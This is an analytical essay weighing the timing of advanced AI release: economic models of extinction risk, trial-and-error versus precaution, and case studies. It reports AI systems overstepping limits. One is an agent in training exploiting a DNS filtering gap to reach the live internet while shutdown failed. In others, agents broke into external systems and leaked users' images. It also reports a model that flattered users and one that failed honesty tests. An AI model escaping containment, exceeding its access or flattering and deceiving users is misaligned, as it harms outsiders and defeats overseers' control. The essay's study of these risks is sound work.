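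Finally, the sum leaves out any deaths that the AI might cause. There are a little over 8 billion people, so 62 million is about 0.75 percent of them. Even if a safe AI would end all death on the day of its release, delaying it a year for safety work would save more of the people now alive than would die during the delay, as long as the work cut the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

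### Jones on growth and extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. In his simplest model, AI raises growth in consumption per person to 10 percent a year, compared with the 2 percent that Americans have averaged over the past 150 years. Each year of using it also carries a chance δ that everyone dies. Society chooses how many years to run the AI, and another year is worthwhile as long as

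δ × v(c) ≤ g

Here g is the growth rate and v(c) is the value of a year of life, in years of consumption. Jones values a year of American life at about $250,000 and puts yearly consumption at about $40,000, so v(c) is roughly 6 today. If δ is 1 percent and g is 10 percent, another year brings a loss of 6 percent of consumption and a gain of 10 percent, so society should go ahead. But people value their lives more as they get richer, and society should stop when v(c) reaches 10.

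How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists express as γ (gamma). When γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, however rich a person is. When γ is 2 or more, the gains shrink so fast that well-being approaches a ceiling. Jones gets these results with δ at 1 percent.

| γ | Years of using the AI | Consumption grows by a factor of | Total chance of extinction |
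|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If δ is 2 percent instead, the first year already costs 12 percent of consumption, and society should never switch the AI on, whatever the value of γ. With γ at 1, raising δ by one percentage point therefore reduces the optimal period of very rapid growth from forty years to none. This sensitivity is alarming because Jones admits that his values for δ are "completely made up".

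Jones then built a second model, in which society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts AI. Without AI, incomes grow by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, for a life expectancy of 100 years. He calculated the largest risk worth taking if AI brings 10 percent growth, and if it brings a *singularity*, defined as infinite consumption at once. He did each calculation with death rates unchanged and with death rates halved, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years.

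*Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, puts people's measured γ at around 1.5, between the values Jones chose. The row for 1.5 below uses that number in his formula, and the other rows are his own.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 34% | 17% | 38% |
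| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, even infinite wealth adds surprisingly little to well-being. In Jones's calculations, the average American's well-being is 6 and the maximum is 7, so unlimited consumption can add only one unit. If incomes would otherwise stand still, that gain would justify up to a one-in-seven chance of extinction. But ordinary growth would deliver about half of that gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to one in fourteen, or 7.1 percent.

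Longer lives alone justify a 25 percent risk of extinction in Jones's calculation. He discounts the future by 1 percent a year on top of a 1 percent death rate, so halving the death rate lowers the combined rate from 2 percent to 1.5 percent and makes the expected remainder of a life worth a third more. Cancer and extinction are both ways of dying, and Jones (2025) said in later slides that only the total risk matters for each person.

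Andreessen writes mostly about growth and abundance, but in Jones's model, abundance justifies only a modest risk for a country that is already rich, unless γ is close to 1. Nearly all of the case for a large gamble comes from medicine, and Jones simply assumes that AI will halve death rates. Rapid growth is also uncertain. Houlden (2024), which extends the model, cites a tentative estimate of a 30 percent chance that growth will exceed 30 percent a year for at least ten years before 2100.

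Caring more about the future can either raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones lowered the discount rate, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption (with γ at 2) fell from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if death rates stayed the same, because more future generations stood to lose. But it rose from 30 to 91 percent if AI halved death rates, because those generations would live longer too. I would not read much into the 91 percent figure, which is so high because the discount rate is close to zero and the value of the longer-lived future approaches infinity.

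Jones notes that his models leave out the possibility that safety research might lower the risk, in which case it may be better to wait until it has. He also notes that they treat the certain death of a tenth of the population as equal to a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies, although many people think extinction is far worse. In later work he asks how much society should spend to reduce the danger, and in his slides he compares it with the Covid pandemic, when society in effect gave up about 4 percent of GDP to reduce deaths.

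### Bostrom and the people now alive

Bostrom is known partly for warning about superintelligence, so his latest paper on it, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), surprised many readers. In it, he compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die at once from an operation but will certainly die of the disease without one. He objects to comparing AI development to Russian roulette, because a roulette player who puts down the gun is safe, whereas everyone now alive is going to die.

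He takes what philosophers call a person-affecting view, which here means that he counts only the interests of people who already exist. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, as opposed to never, therefore lengthens the average life if

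(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. The inequality holds for any x below 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years to life, the limit would be 33 percent.

Few people propose never building superintelligence, so the more useful question is how long to wait. Bostrom assumes that safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. The best delay is then

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

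where p is the risk today, r is the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. Some of his results follow.

| Share of risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
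| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Long delays make sense only when the danger is high and safety work is neither very fast nor hopelessly slow. Fast work is soon finished, so a long delay is unnecessary, and if the work is hopelessly slow, people die during the delay without AI becoming much safer.

An assumption behind the table exaggerates the harm of a short delay. Bostrom turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent a year. But the 170,000 daily deaths he cites come to only about 0.75 percent of the population a year, since most people are young enough to have decades left. For a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, using 0.75 percent in his formula lengthens the best delay from eight months to about eleven years (or nine, allowing for the ageing of people now alive). His argument against never building superintelligence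 still holds after this correction, but his preference for short delays is much less well supported.

Bostrom tries many variations. Discounting future years by 3 percent lengthens most of the waits, and a better quality of life after AI shortens them. He also allows for people who value each extra year of life slightly less than the one before. Someone with these preferences would still accept nearly a 40 percent chance of immediate death to double the value of their remaining life, which seems much bolder than most people are.

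Bostrom's most practical suggestion is to move quickly until advanced AI exists and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Before advanced AI exists, safety researchers have to study weaker systems and guess. Once it exists, they can test the real system, perhaps with its help, so he expects a few months of rapid safety progress followed by diminishing returns. The advice depends on developers being able to stop once they have built the system, and on that system being safe to study.

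Bostrom says that the analysis does not by itself support any policy. He also warns that an attempted pause could drive the work underground or into military programmes, or become permanent. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, nonetheless headed his summary of the paper "so we should go for it" (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*). With this kind of reception in mind, the mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, accuses Bostrom of setting up a position from which he can always retreat by saying that he was only working out what one moral view implies.

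Häggström's main objection is that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom and Jones both find that people's interests differ. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable, and Bostrom argues that a society which gives priority to the worst off should move faster for that reason. But that is also a reason to ask these groups what they want, and their preferences might differ from the model's results.

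Readers on LessWrong raised other objections to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Jan Kulveit pointed out that a count of healthy years leaves out other things existing people want, such as happy lives for their children and for the world not to end. Others noted that AI might produce outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude, or that research on ageing might lengthen lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress against ageing would justify a longer wait. He defended his moral premise as one part of a more complicated view, and argued that governments already spend far more on living citizens than on future ones.

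This case depends heavily on how much future generations count. In 2003 Bostrom himself showed that if they count fully, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept a higher one. This is worrying if the people who decide when to launch AGI are thinking of their own lifespans.

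### The missing estimate

Even if Andreessen is right about growth and medicine, a critic can object that he never estimates the chance of disaster. He mentions existential risk in the manifesto only in a list of enemies. He argued earlier that AI has no wish to kill anyone. If correct, that would rule out one route to catastrophe, but not misuse, which he concedes is a risk, or a system that does great damage while pursuing a goal people gave it. He asserts that the benefits outweigh the harms but counts only the benefits. In Jones's first model, raising the yearly risk from 1 percent to 2 percent is enough to reverse the conclusion.

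The optimists' best reply is that nobody else has a reliable estimate either, and that waiting for one is not a neutral choice when 170,000 people die every day. They can also use Jones's and Bostrom's results to argue that if AI would at least halve death rates, the highest acceptable risk is somewhere between 25 percent and nearly 100 percent. Risks of 2 percent and 10 percent are both below that limit, so a person doesn't need to know which figure is right to find the risk acceptable.

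That argument works well against a permanent ban on advanced AI, at least for those who accept that only people alive today matter, but it is much weaker against a delay of a few years. The case for a delay depends on how much safer each extra year would make the launch. An optimist who wants to hurry has to argue that another year of work would lower the risk by less than about three-quarters of a percentage point, and Andreessen doesn't estimate that either.

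## Whether harms can be corrected after release

People who believe harms can be corrected after release doubt that waiting another year would make a launch much safer, because they think people learn what is wrong with a technology mainly by using it. If so, a developer who waits gives up a year of benefits and learns little.

### The argument for trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the classic case for resilience in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He distinguished resilience, the ability to cope with whatever goes wrong, from anticipation, the attempt to predict and prevent dangers. He argued that most of the dangers people imagine never happen, and that a society that guards against all of them has fewer resources to deal with one it didn't foresee. Wealth, knowledge and flexible institutions, by contrast, help against nearly any danger.

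Wildavsky also thought that safety and danger usually come together, as in a vaccine that protects most people and hurts a few. A rule that forbids any trial until somebody proves it harmless, which he called "trial without error", also prevents the safer products that the trial would have led to. But he favoured anticipation where people understand a danger well and the remedy is fairly safe. He also wanted trials to be small and varied so that each mistake would do little harm, whereas a software update can reach hundreds of millions of people overnight.

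Adam Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, turned the idea into a policy in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argued that innovators should be free to experiment by default, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to show that serious harm would follow. He would leave most problems to education, competition, industry standards and lawsuits. He thought that basing policy on worst-case scenarios would prevent the best outcomes. His main example was the internet, which Americans had built without asking for a licence. But he accepted restrictions in advance where the harm would be immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. Many of AI's critics could accept that rule but would argue with him about whether advanced AI falls under the exception.

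Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the argument about AI in May 2024 by comparing it to jet aircraft. Nobody in 1925, he said, could usefully have worked on the safety of airliners that carry hundreds of people across oceans at nearly the speed of sound, because the turbojet didn't exist yet. Engineers made jets safe through decades of refinement, and LeCun expected them to do the same with AI.

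The early history of jet travel partly supports him. Two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air in early 1954, killing 56 people. Britain grounded the fleet, engineers put a fuselage in a water tank and varied the pressure until it burst, and manufacturers everywhere learned about metal fatigue. But a plane crash is easy to notice, it kills a limited number of people, and authorities can ground the other planes. Airlines also need a regulator's approval before they carry passengers in a new design, so aviation is a poor example of permissionless innovation.

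OpenAI based its early strategy on similar reasoning. It called the approach *iterative deployment*, which means releasing a series of gradually more capable systems and learning from each. In 2019 it released its language model GPT-2 in stages over nine months while watching for misuse. Sam Altman's essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (February 2023) argued that gradual release gives people and institutions time to adapt and keeps developers from having only one chance to get things right. OpenAI's website still lists real-world feedback among its safety methods. Its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) remarked on how much daily life had continued as before after computers passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse like a person.

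OpenAI always combined this approach with testing before release. Altman also warned in his essay that the balance between the benefits and harms of release might shift, for instance if new models gave too much help to malicious people, and said the company would then change its plans for continuous deployment.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for resilience without claiming that AI is inevitable. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they reject technological determinism and expect AI to transform society over decades, roughly as electricity did. Organizations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which gives people time to notice problems. They also argue that nobody can make a model safe by changing the model alone. A request for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, so email filters and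 bank checks are better places to stop the fraud. They want incident reporting, whistleblower protection and stronger defences throughout society, and they oppose confining powerful AI to a few companies, since one failure there could affect everybody.

This is the most persuasive version of the correction claim, because Narayanan and Kapoor explain why there would be time to correct harms. Their argument holds for harms that spread only as fast as banks, hospitals and schools adopt AI, but it is weaker for a system that does damage before anyone has adopted it.

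### American policy from 2025

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration. President Trump had already revoked an order by President Biden that required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. In June the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

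The administration's AI Action Plan, which followed in July, called for a "try-first" culture in American industry and for regulatory sandboxes, where companies could quickly deploy and test AI tools and share what they learned. Officials still planned to anticipate some harms by having the renamed institute evaluate frontier models for risks to national security.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop the states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, but in July the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Supporters of these measures feared fifty conflicting sets of rules, which would burden small companies. But correcting harm after release requires somebody with the authority to order a correction, and in 2025 the states were doing most of this enforcement. If the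 federal government neither screens products nor lets anyone else act on complaints, it is relying on companies to correct themselves.

By June 2026 the administration was moving away from permissionless innovation. AInauten, a German site that covers AI, relayed reports that OpenAI would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because of pressure from the White House. Altman reportedly told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer.

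### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the main difficulty with correction in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses, habits and other technologies depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI, describes the same dilemma for governments. If they act early, they may stifle innovation or lock in bad rules, and if they act late, they may lose the chance to govern AI at all. The essay adds that governments have less time with AI because its capabilities advance over months instead of decades.

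The severity of the dilemma depends on what a company releases. If a model runs only on the company's own computers, the company can switch it off within hours. If the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, it can't recall them, because anyone may have kept a copy. Even a model that is technically easy to switch off can be hard to withdraw once people depend on it.

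Collingridge agreed with Wildavsky that foresight is weak. He advised people to keep alternatives available and to choose technologies whose faults will show up quickly and be easy to correct, rather than to forbid new technologies. But a society that wants to rely on correcting harms later has to make those choices early, before there is proof of harm.

### A worked example

Suppose a company can release a product now or wait one period while researchers find out whether it is dangerous. The product brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, with a 5 percent chance that it also does harm.

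First suppose the harm is a loss of 100 and the company can withdraw the product if the harm appears. If the company releases now, its expected gain in the first period is 10 minus 5 percent of 100, or 5. In the second period it keeps the product on the market only if the product has turned out to be safe, so it expects 95 percent of 10, or 9.5, for a total of 14.5. If the company waits, it gets nothing in the first period and 9.5 in the second.

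If nobody can withdraw the product, the damage continues and eventually reaches 1,000. Release is then worth two gains of 10 minus 5 percent of 1,000, or −30, while waiting is still worth 9.5.

| | Release now | Wait and learn |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of 100, reversible release | 14.5 | 9.5 |
| Harm of 1,000, irreversible release | −30 | 9.5 |

Being able to reverse a release helps only if the damage builds up over time. If the whole loss of 1,000 came at once, releasing the product would be worth −30.5 even if the company withdrew it the next day. With a 5 percent chance of harm, releasing a reversible product is better than waiting only if the loss from that harm is less than 200.

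The example so far assumes that researchers learn everything they need to know during the wait. Suppose instead that they can learn only from release. A company that waits then knows no more in the second period than in the first. With the smaller harm, it would release late and get only 10 minus 5, or 5, so the case for immediate release is stronger than before. With the larger harm, release is as bad a bet in the second period as in the first, so the company does best never to release. It gets 0 rather than −30, but society never benefits from a product that was 95 percent likely to be safe.

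A small trial can sometimes solve this problem. If the company releases the irreversible product to 1 percent of users, and the harm is proportional to the number of users, the trial loses 0.4 on average. If the trial also reliably reveals the danger, the whole plan is worth about 9.1, nearly as much as learning in a laboratory. But the trial may miss a harm that is rare or slow to appear. And some harms don't shrink with the number of users, so a trial is as dangerous as a full release. One leaked pathogen, or one AI system that escapes its developers' control, may be enough to cause them.

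### Acemoglu and Lensman, and Gans's reply

Two economic models of AI adoption differ mainly on whether people can learn without release. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, suppose that people can. In their model, each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new one may lead to a disaster, and some of the sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. While no disaster happens, people grow more confident that none will:

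dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

Here μ is the believed chance that the technology is of the disastrous kind, and λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive if so. When the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should adopt it once

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (D − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

Q_N and Q_O are the current quality of the new and old technologies, and g_N and g_O are their growth rates. η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back, ρ is the discount rate, and D is the damage as a multiple of the sector's output. The left side is the sector's gain today from switching. The right side is the expected loss, which includes the old technology's lost output and the lasting damage.

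The condition has a surprising consequence when damage is large. A faster-growing technology should then spread more slowly. As g_N approaches ρ, the last fraction becomes very large, because more capable technology does more damage and the damage grows along with it. The benefits of the technology lie mostly in the distant future, so a few years' delay costs little. (In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.)

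In their numerical example, the estimated chance of a disaster starts at 20 percent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors that have adopted the technology can't go back, and damage is one to five times a sector's output. If the technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 percent a year, the best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption. If it raises growth to 3.8 percent, the best path takes nearly 60. The equation for beliefs helps explain the slow pace, since twenty years without a disaster lower the estimate from 20 percent to only about 8.

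Private companies would adopt the technology faster, because each bears only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A tax on use could make companies pay for the rest of the damage, if officials knew enough to set it separately for each sector. Otherwise, the two economists suggest letting low-risk sectors use the technology freely and keeping it out of high-risk ones until it has a record of safety.

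They advise caution about all of this. The 20 percent is the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, doubled to allow for lesser disasters. They also assume, for simplicity, that people learn at the same rate however widely the technology is used. They defend this assumption by arguing that people can recognize many misuses before adoption is widespread.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, drops that assumption. He calls it "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which the chance of discovering a harm is equal to the share of the economy that has adopted AI. Like the worked example, his model has two periods. If people can reverse adoption, full adoption at once is worthwhile whenever

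μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

where b is the benefit per period, d is the damage per period and δ is the weight given to the second period. (Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but his own equation for the payoff gives a plus.) With a benefit of 10, damage of 100 and equal weight on both periods, the limit is about 18 percent. Someone who ignored the value of learning would stop at 10 percent.

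Gans summarizes how the chance to learn changes adoption in the first period. In his summary, optimists expect the benefits to exceed the harms on average, and pessimists expect the opposite.

| | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for some pessimists |
| Lab learning | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

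The result in the upper right cell is the least obvious. If the benefit and damage are the same as before, adoption is permanent, and there is no learning, a planner who puts the chance of harm at 9 percent would adopt AI everywhere, and one who puts it at 11 percent would not adopt it at all. With learning by doing, Gans's payoffs imply that the first should adopt it in about 56 percent of the economy and the second in about 45 percent, so the two would recommend similar policies.

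Gans has good reason to think that some harms show up only in use, since a laboratory can't reproduce how millions of people react to a technology and to one another. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his argument, gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples. He accepts that testing beforehand works well for drugs and building materials, which behave in the laboratory much as they do outside it. He also writes mainly about familiar kinds of harm, and says most fears of catastrophe are about AGI, not current systems.

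In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), a newspaper article, Gans accepts that AI's unintended consequences will probably be hard to reverse and recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't follow from his model, in which an experiment on 1 percent of the economy has only a 1 percent chance of revealing a harm. It depends on small experiments being more likely to reveal harms than their size suggests.

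He also recommends supporting several designs for AI, so that there is an alternative if the dominant one proves harmful. His precedent is nuclear power. Military requirements influenced the early choice of reactor, and the industry stayed with it although other designs might have been safer or more efficient. His recommendation is close to Collingridge's advice.

The two models are therefore easier to reconcile than they look. Schools will find out from teenagers' experience whether chatbots stop them from learning to write, but a developer can test whether an AI system can break into a bank's computers before giving any customer access to it. Neither model supports a single pace for all AI.

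### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The new version flattered users excessively and sometimes dangerously. It praised ridiculous business ideas and congratulated people who said they had stopped taking their medication. Users noticed almost at once and posted examples, and on 28 April the company began restoring the previous version.

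OpenAI explained in May that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had been limiting flattery. The model had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that it was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released it.

Correction after release worked quickly here, but the users who found the fault were also the ones it harmed. ChatGPT had about 500 million users a week at the time, and nobody knows how many of them took bad advice. The small trial failed because OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the model. People like flattery, so the fault looked like an improvement in the results. Some testers had already sensed a problem before release, so it's not clear that release was needed to reveal it.

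Withdrawing the whole model was harder. OpenAI could switch it off as easily as ever, but some users had come to think of it as a friend. When the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people protested that it restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. It did not remove the model from ChatGPT until February 2026.

### Character.AI

Character.AI let people talk to chatbots that played fictional characters. A 13-year-old girl in Colorado who had confided in one killed herself in November 2023, and a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself in February 2024. The public learned of the danger mostly from bereaved parents. The boy's mother sued in October 2024, alleging that a chatbot had drawn her son into an emotional and sexualized relationship and had not responded properly when he talked about suicide. The girl's family sued in September 2025.

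The company added warnings and built a separate model for teenagers. In November 2025, two years after the girl's death, it barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations. In January 2026 the company and Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology, agreed to settle with several families on undisclosed terms.

The lawsuits made the company change its product and settle with some of the families, so a defender of the correction claim can say that the system worked in the end. But two years is a long time for a fault of this kind to last, and it was found through harm to children. People could have suspected before a mass release that a chatbot that imitates a lover might be bad for a lonely 14-year-old.

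Thierer relied on lawsuits to do much of the correcting, and Gans, in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that liability after the fact works better than restrictions beforehand in many scenarios. But a company can't lose more than it has, so once possible damages exceed its assets, increasing them gives it no further reason to be careful. Economists call such a defendant "judgment-proof". An AI start-up could easily be judgment-proof, and a large company would be too if the harm were large enough.

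Biilmann (2026), a co-founder of the web company Netlify, is more hopeful in *Natural pacing through human accountability*. Biilmann thinks AI is unlikely to go from harmless to catastrophic without serious accidents in between. If courts and customers hold companies responsible for those accidents, Biilmann argues, no company could keep causing them and stay in business, and development will slow to a safe pace without special rules for AI. Biilmann compares two makers of driverless taxis. Waymo expanded only as fast as it could do so safely, while Cruise launched too early and collapsed after an accident involving one of its cars and a pedestrian.

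The comparison is good, but it leaves out the regulator. Cruise could not operate in San Francisco without state permits, and in October 2023 California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended them, partly because it believed Cruise had misrepresented what happened. Accountability slowed Cruise down so quickly because the state already required permits. Biilmann is probably right that small accidents will usually come before large ones, but they help only if people who hear about them can stop the next one.

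### OpenAI's training pauses

In 2026 OpenAI twice stopped training some of its models because of what it had found before releasing them. The first pause came after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had halted reinforcement learning (training by reward for success at tasks) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run remained on hold. It had also decided on 7 August that an unreleased model called Astra might be critically dangerous in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused development for safety, and that its own policy had committed it to pause once a model reached that level.

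According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company was sure by September that the model, with suitable tools, could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The company's evaluators learned this before any customer could use the model.

OpenAI wrote that the pause brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring system needed about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it checked. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* added that customers would not pay for the system, and that Anthropic saw no need to slow down. In this case, the developer paid for its caution and a rival had a chance to benefit.

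The new safeguards soon failed. On 20 September, an agent in training that was supposed to be searching an offline copy of the web found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which translates web addresses into numerical ones, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown didn't work and the model ran for another two and a half hours. A month earlier, OpenAI had said publicly that it expected staff to pause an activity if they could not dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes.

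In a statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI admitted that its safety argument for the run had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. It stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any other work in which they used tools. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reported that training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, frontier training now has no live internet connection, and a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

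These events are a problem for both sides. OpenAI found the dangers without releasing the models, so release was not the only way to learn about them. But the testing harmed outsiders. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the company had acknowledged dozens of other incidents from before the July shutdown. Some affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and in some, agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images.

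Waiting is harmless in the worked example, as is laboratory testing in Gans's model. If a period of testing carried a 1 percent chance of the loss of 1,000, waiting would be worth −0.5 instead of 9.5, which is still much better than −30. But with AI that can act on its own, the developer may expose other people to danger by starting to train the system, long before deciding whether to release it.

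### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, adds that honesty was one of the areas in which it failed. The company's own testers found the fault before the public had the model. OpenAI lost a launch and its customers had to wait until November for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, but this was far less harmful than what Character.AI's users went through.

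OpenAI had also held a model back before. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's nonprofit mission, cites testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee on the company's board. Kolter said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had asked for more information many other times.

This is some evidence that companies can restrain themselves without a law, but OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided what counted as a failure. A company with less money or a more impatient board might have released the same model. The public would then have discovered its dishonesty only after release, as it did with GPT-4o's flattery, and perhaps more slowly, because lies are harder to notice than flattery.

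OpenAI has partly moved away from its early doctrine. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day it confirmed the cancellation, it argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. In October, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it asked governments to strengthen the public institutions that evaluate models before deployment. It still wants to revise the rules as it learns from experience, but it now thinks that learning should begin before release.

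## The case for precaution, and its record

OpenAI argued that developers should have to document the safety of a training run before continuing it. In doing so, it accepted a burden of proof that the correction claim would put on critics. Supporters of the precautionary principle disagree about that burden, so the principle has a weak form and a strong one.

The best-known weak form of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. They agreed that when serious or irreversible damage threatens the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. But this principle doesn't require any particular measure, and a government that rejects one as too expensive has still complied.

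The strong form is much more demanding. Under the UN's World Charter for Nature (1982), people should not go ahead with an activity unless they fully understand its possible harmful effects. In 1998 a group of 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed that the burden of proof should fall on whoever proposes an activity, not on the public. Applied literally to AI, the strong form would prevent anyone from training a more powerful model without first showing that it was safe. Under the weak form, a regulator could require tests before anyone had proved such models dangerous, but would need some reason to think the tests were worth their cost.

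### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, because inaction has risks too. Suppose a regulator has to decide on a new heart drug that may damage the liver. It can't approve the drug, because nobody has shown that the drug is safe. But it can't withhold the drug either, because some patients may die of heart disease without it, and nobody has shown that withholding it is safe.

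Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems helpful only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They focus on dangers they can easily picture, and they mind losing what they have more than missing a gain. Someone who worries only about losing control of AI will likewise overlook the risks of a pause, which might delay a cure or give the lead to a less careful developer.

The philosopher Neil Manson made a similar point in 2002. If the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to forbid an activity, it is also enough to forbid the ban, since someone can always imagine the ban ending in disaster. A 2023 column in Advisor Perspectives complains that people who worry about AI argue this way. In its account, they ask for the probability that AI threatens humanity's existence, and since "zero" is obviously wrong, the discussion moves on to whether everyone should be very cautious.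 The complaint is fair if the argument requires only a probability above zero. But the philosopher Hopster notes that scholars who disagree about nearly everything else in the precautionary principle seem to agree that the threat must be a realistic possibility.

Another objection comes from Martin Peterson, who argues mathematically that the precautionary principle becomes incoherent once someone states it precisely (discussed in Stewart 2025, *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*). As a simple illustration, if people must always choose the option less likely to end in catastrophe, they have to give up a cure for cancer to avoid a one-in-a-trillion increase in that risk.

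Sunstein objects to the strong form of the precautionary principle as a general rule, but he proposed a narrower "anti-catastrophe principle" for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. It allows people to guard against the worst case as long as they also consider the downsides of the protection, and it might cover advanced AI.

### Two repairs

Stephen Gardiner proposed a precautionary rule in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He began with maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is absurd as a rule for everyday life. The economist John Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker choosing between a dull job at home and a good one in Chicago. Maximin favours the dull job because the plane to Chicago might crash.

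Gardiner took three conditions for using maximin from the philosopher John Rawls, and added the last of these four himself.

- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
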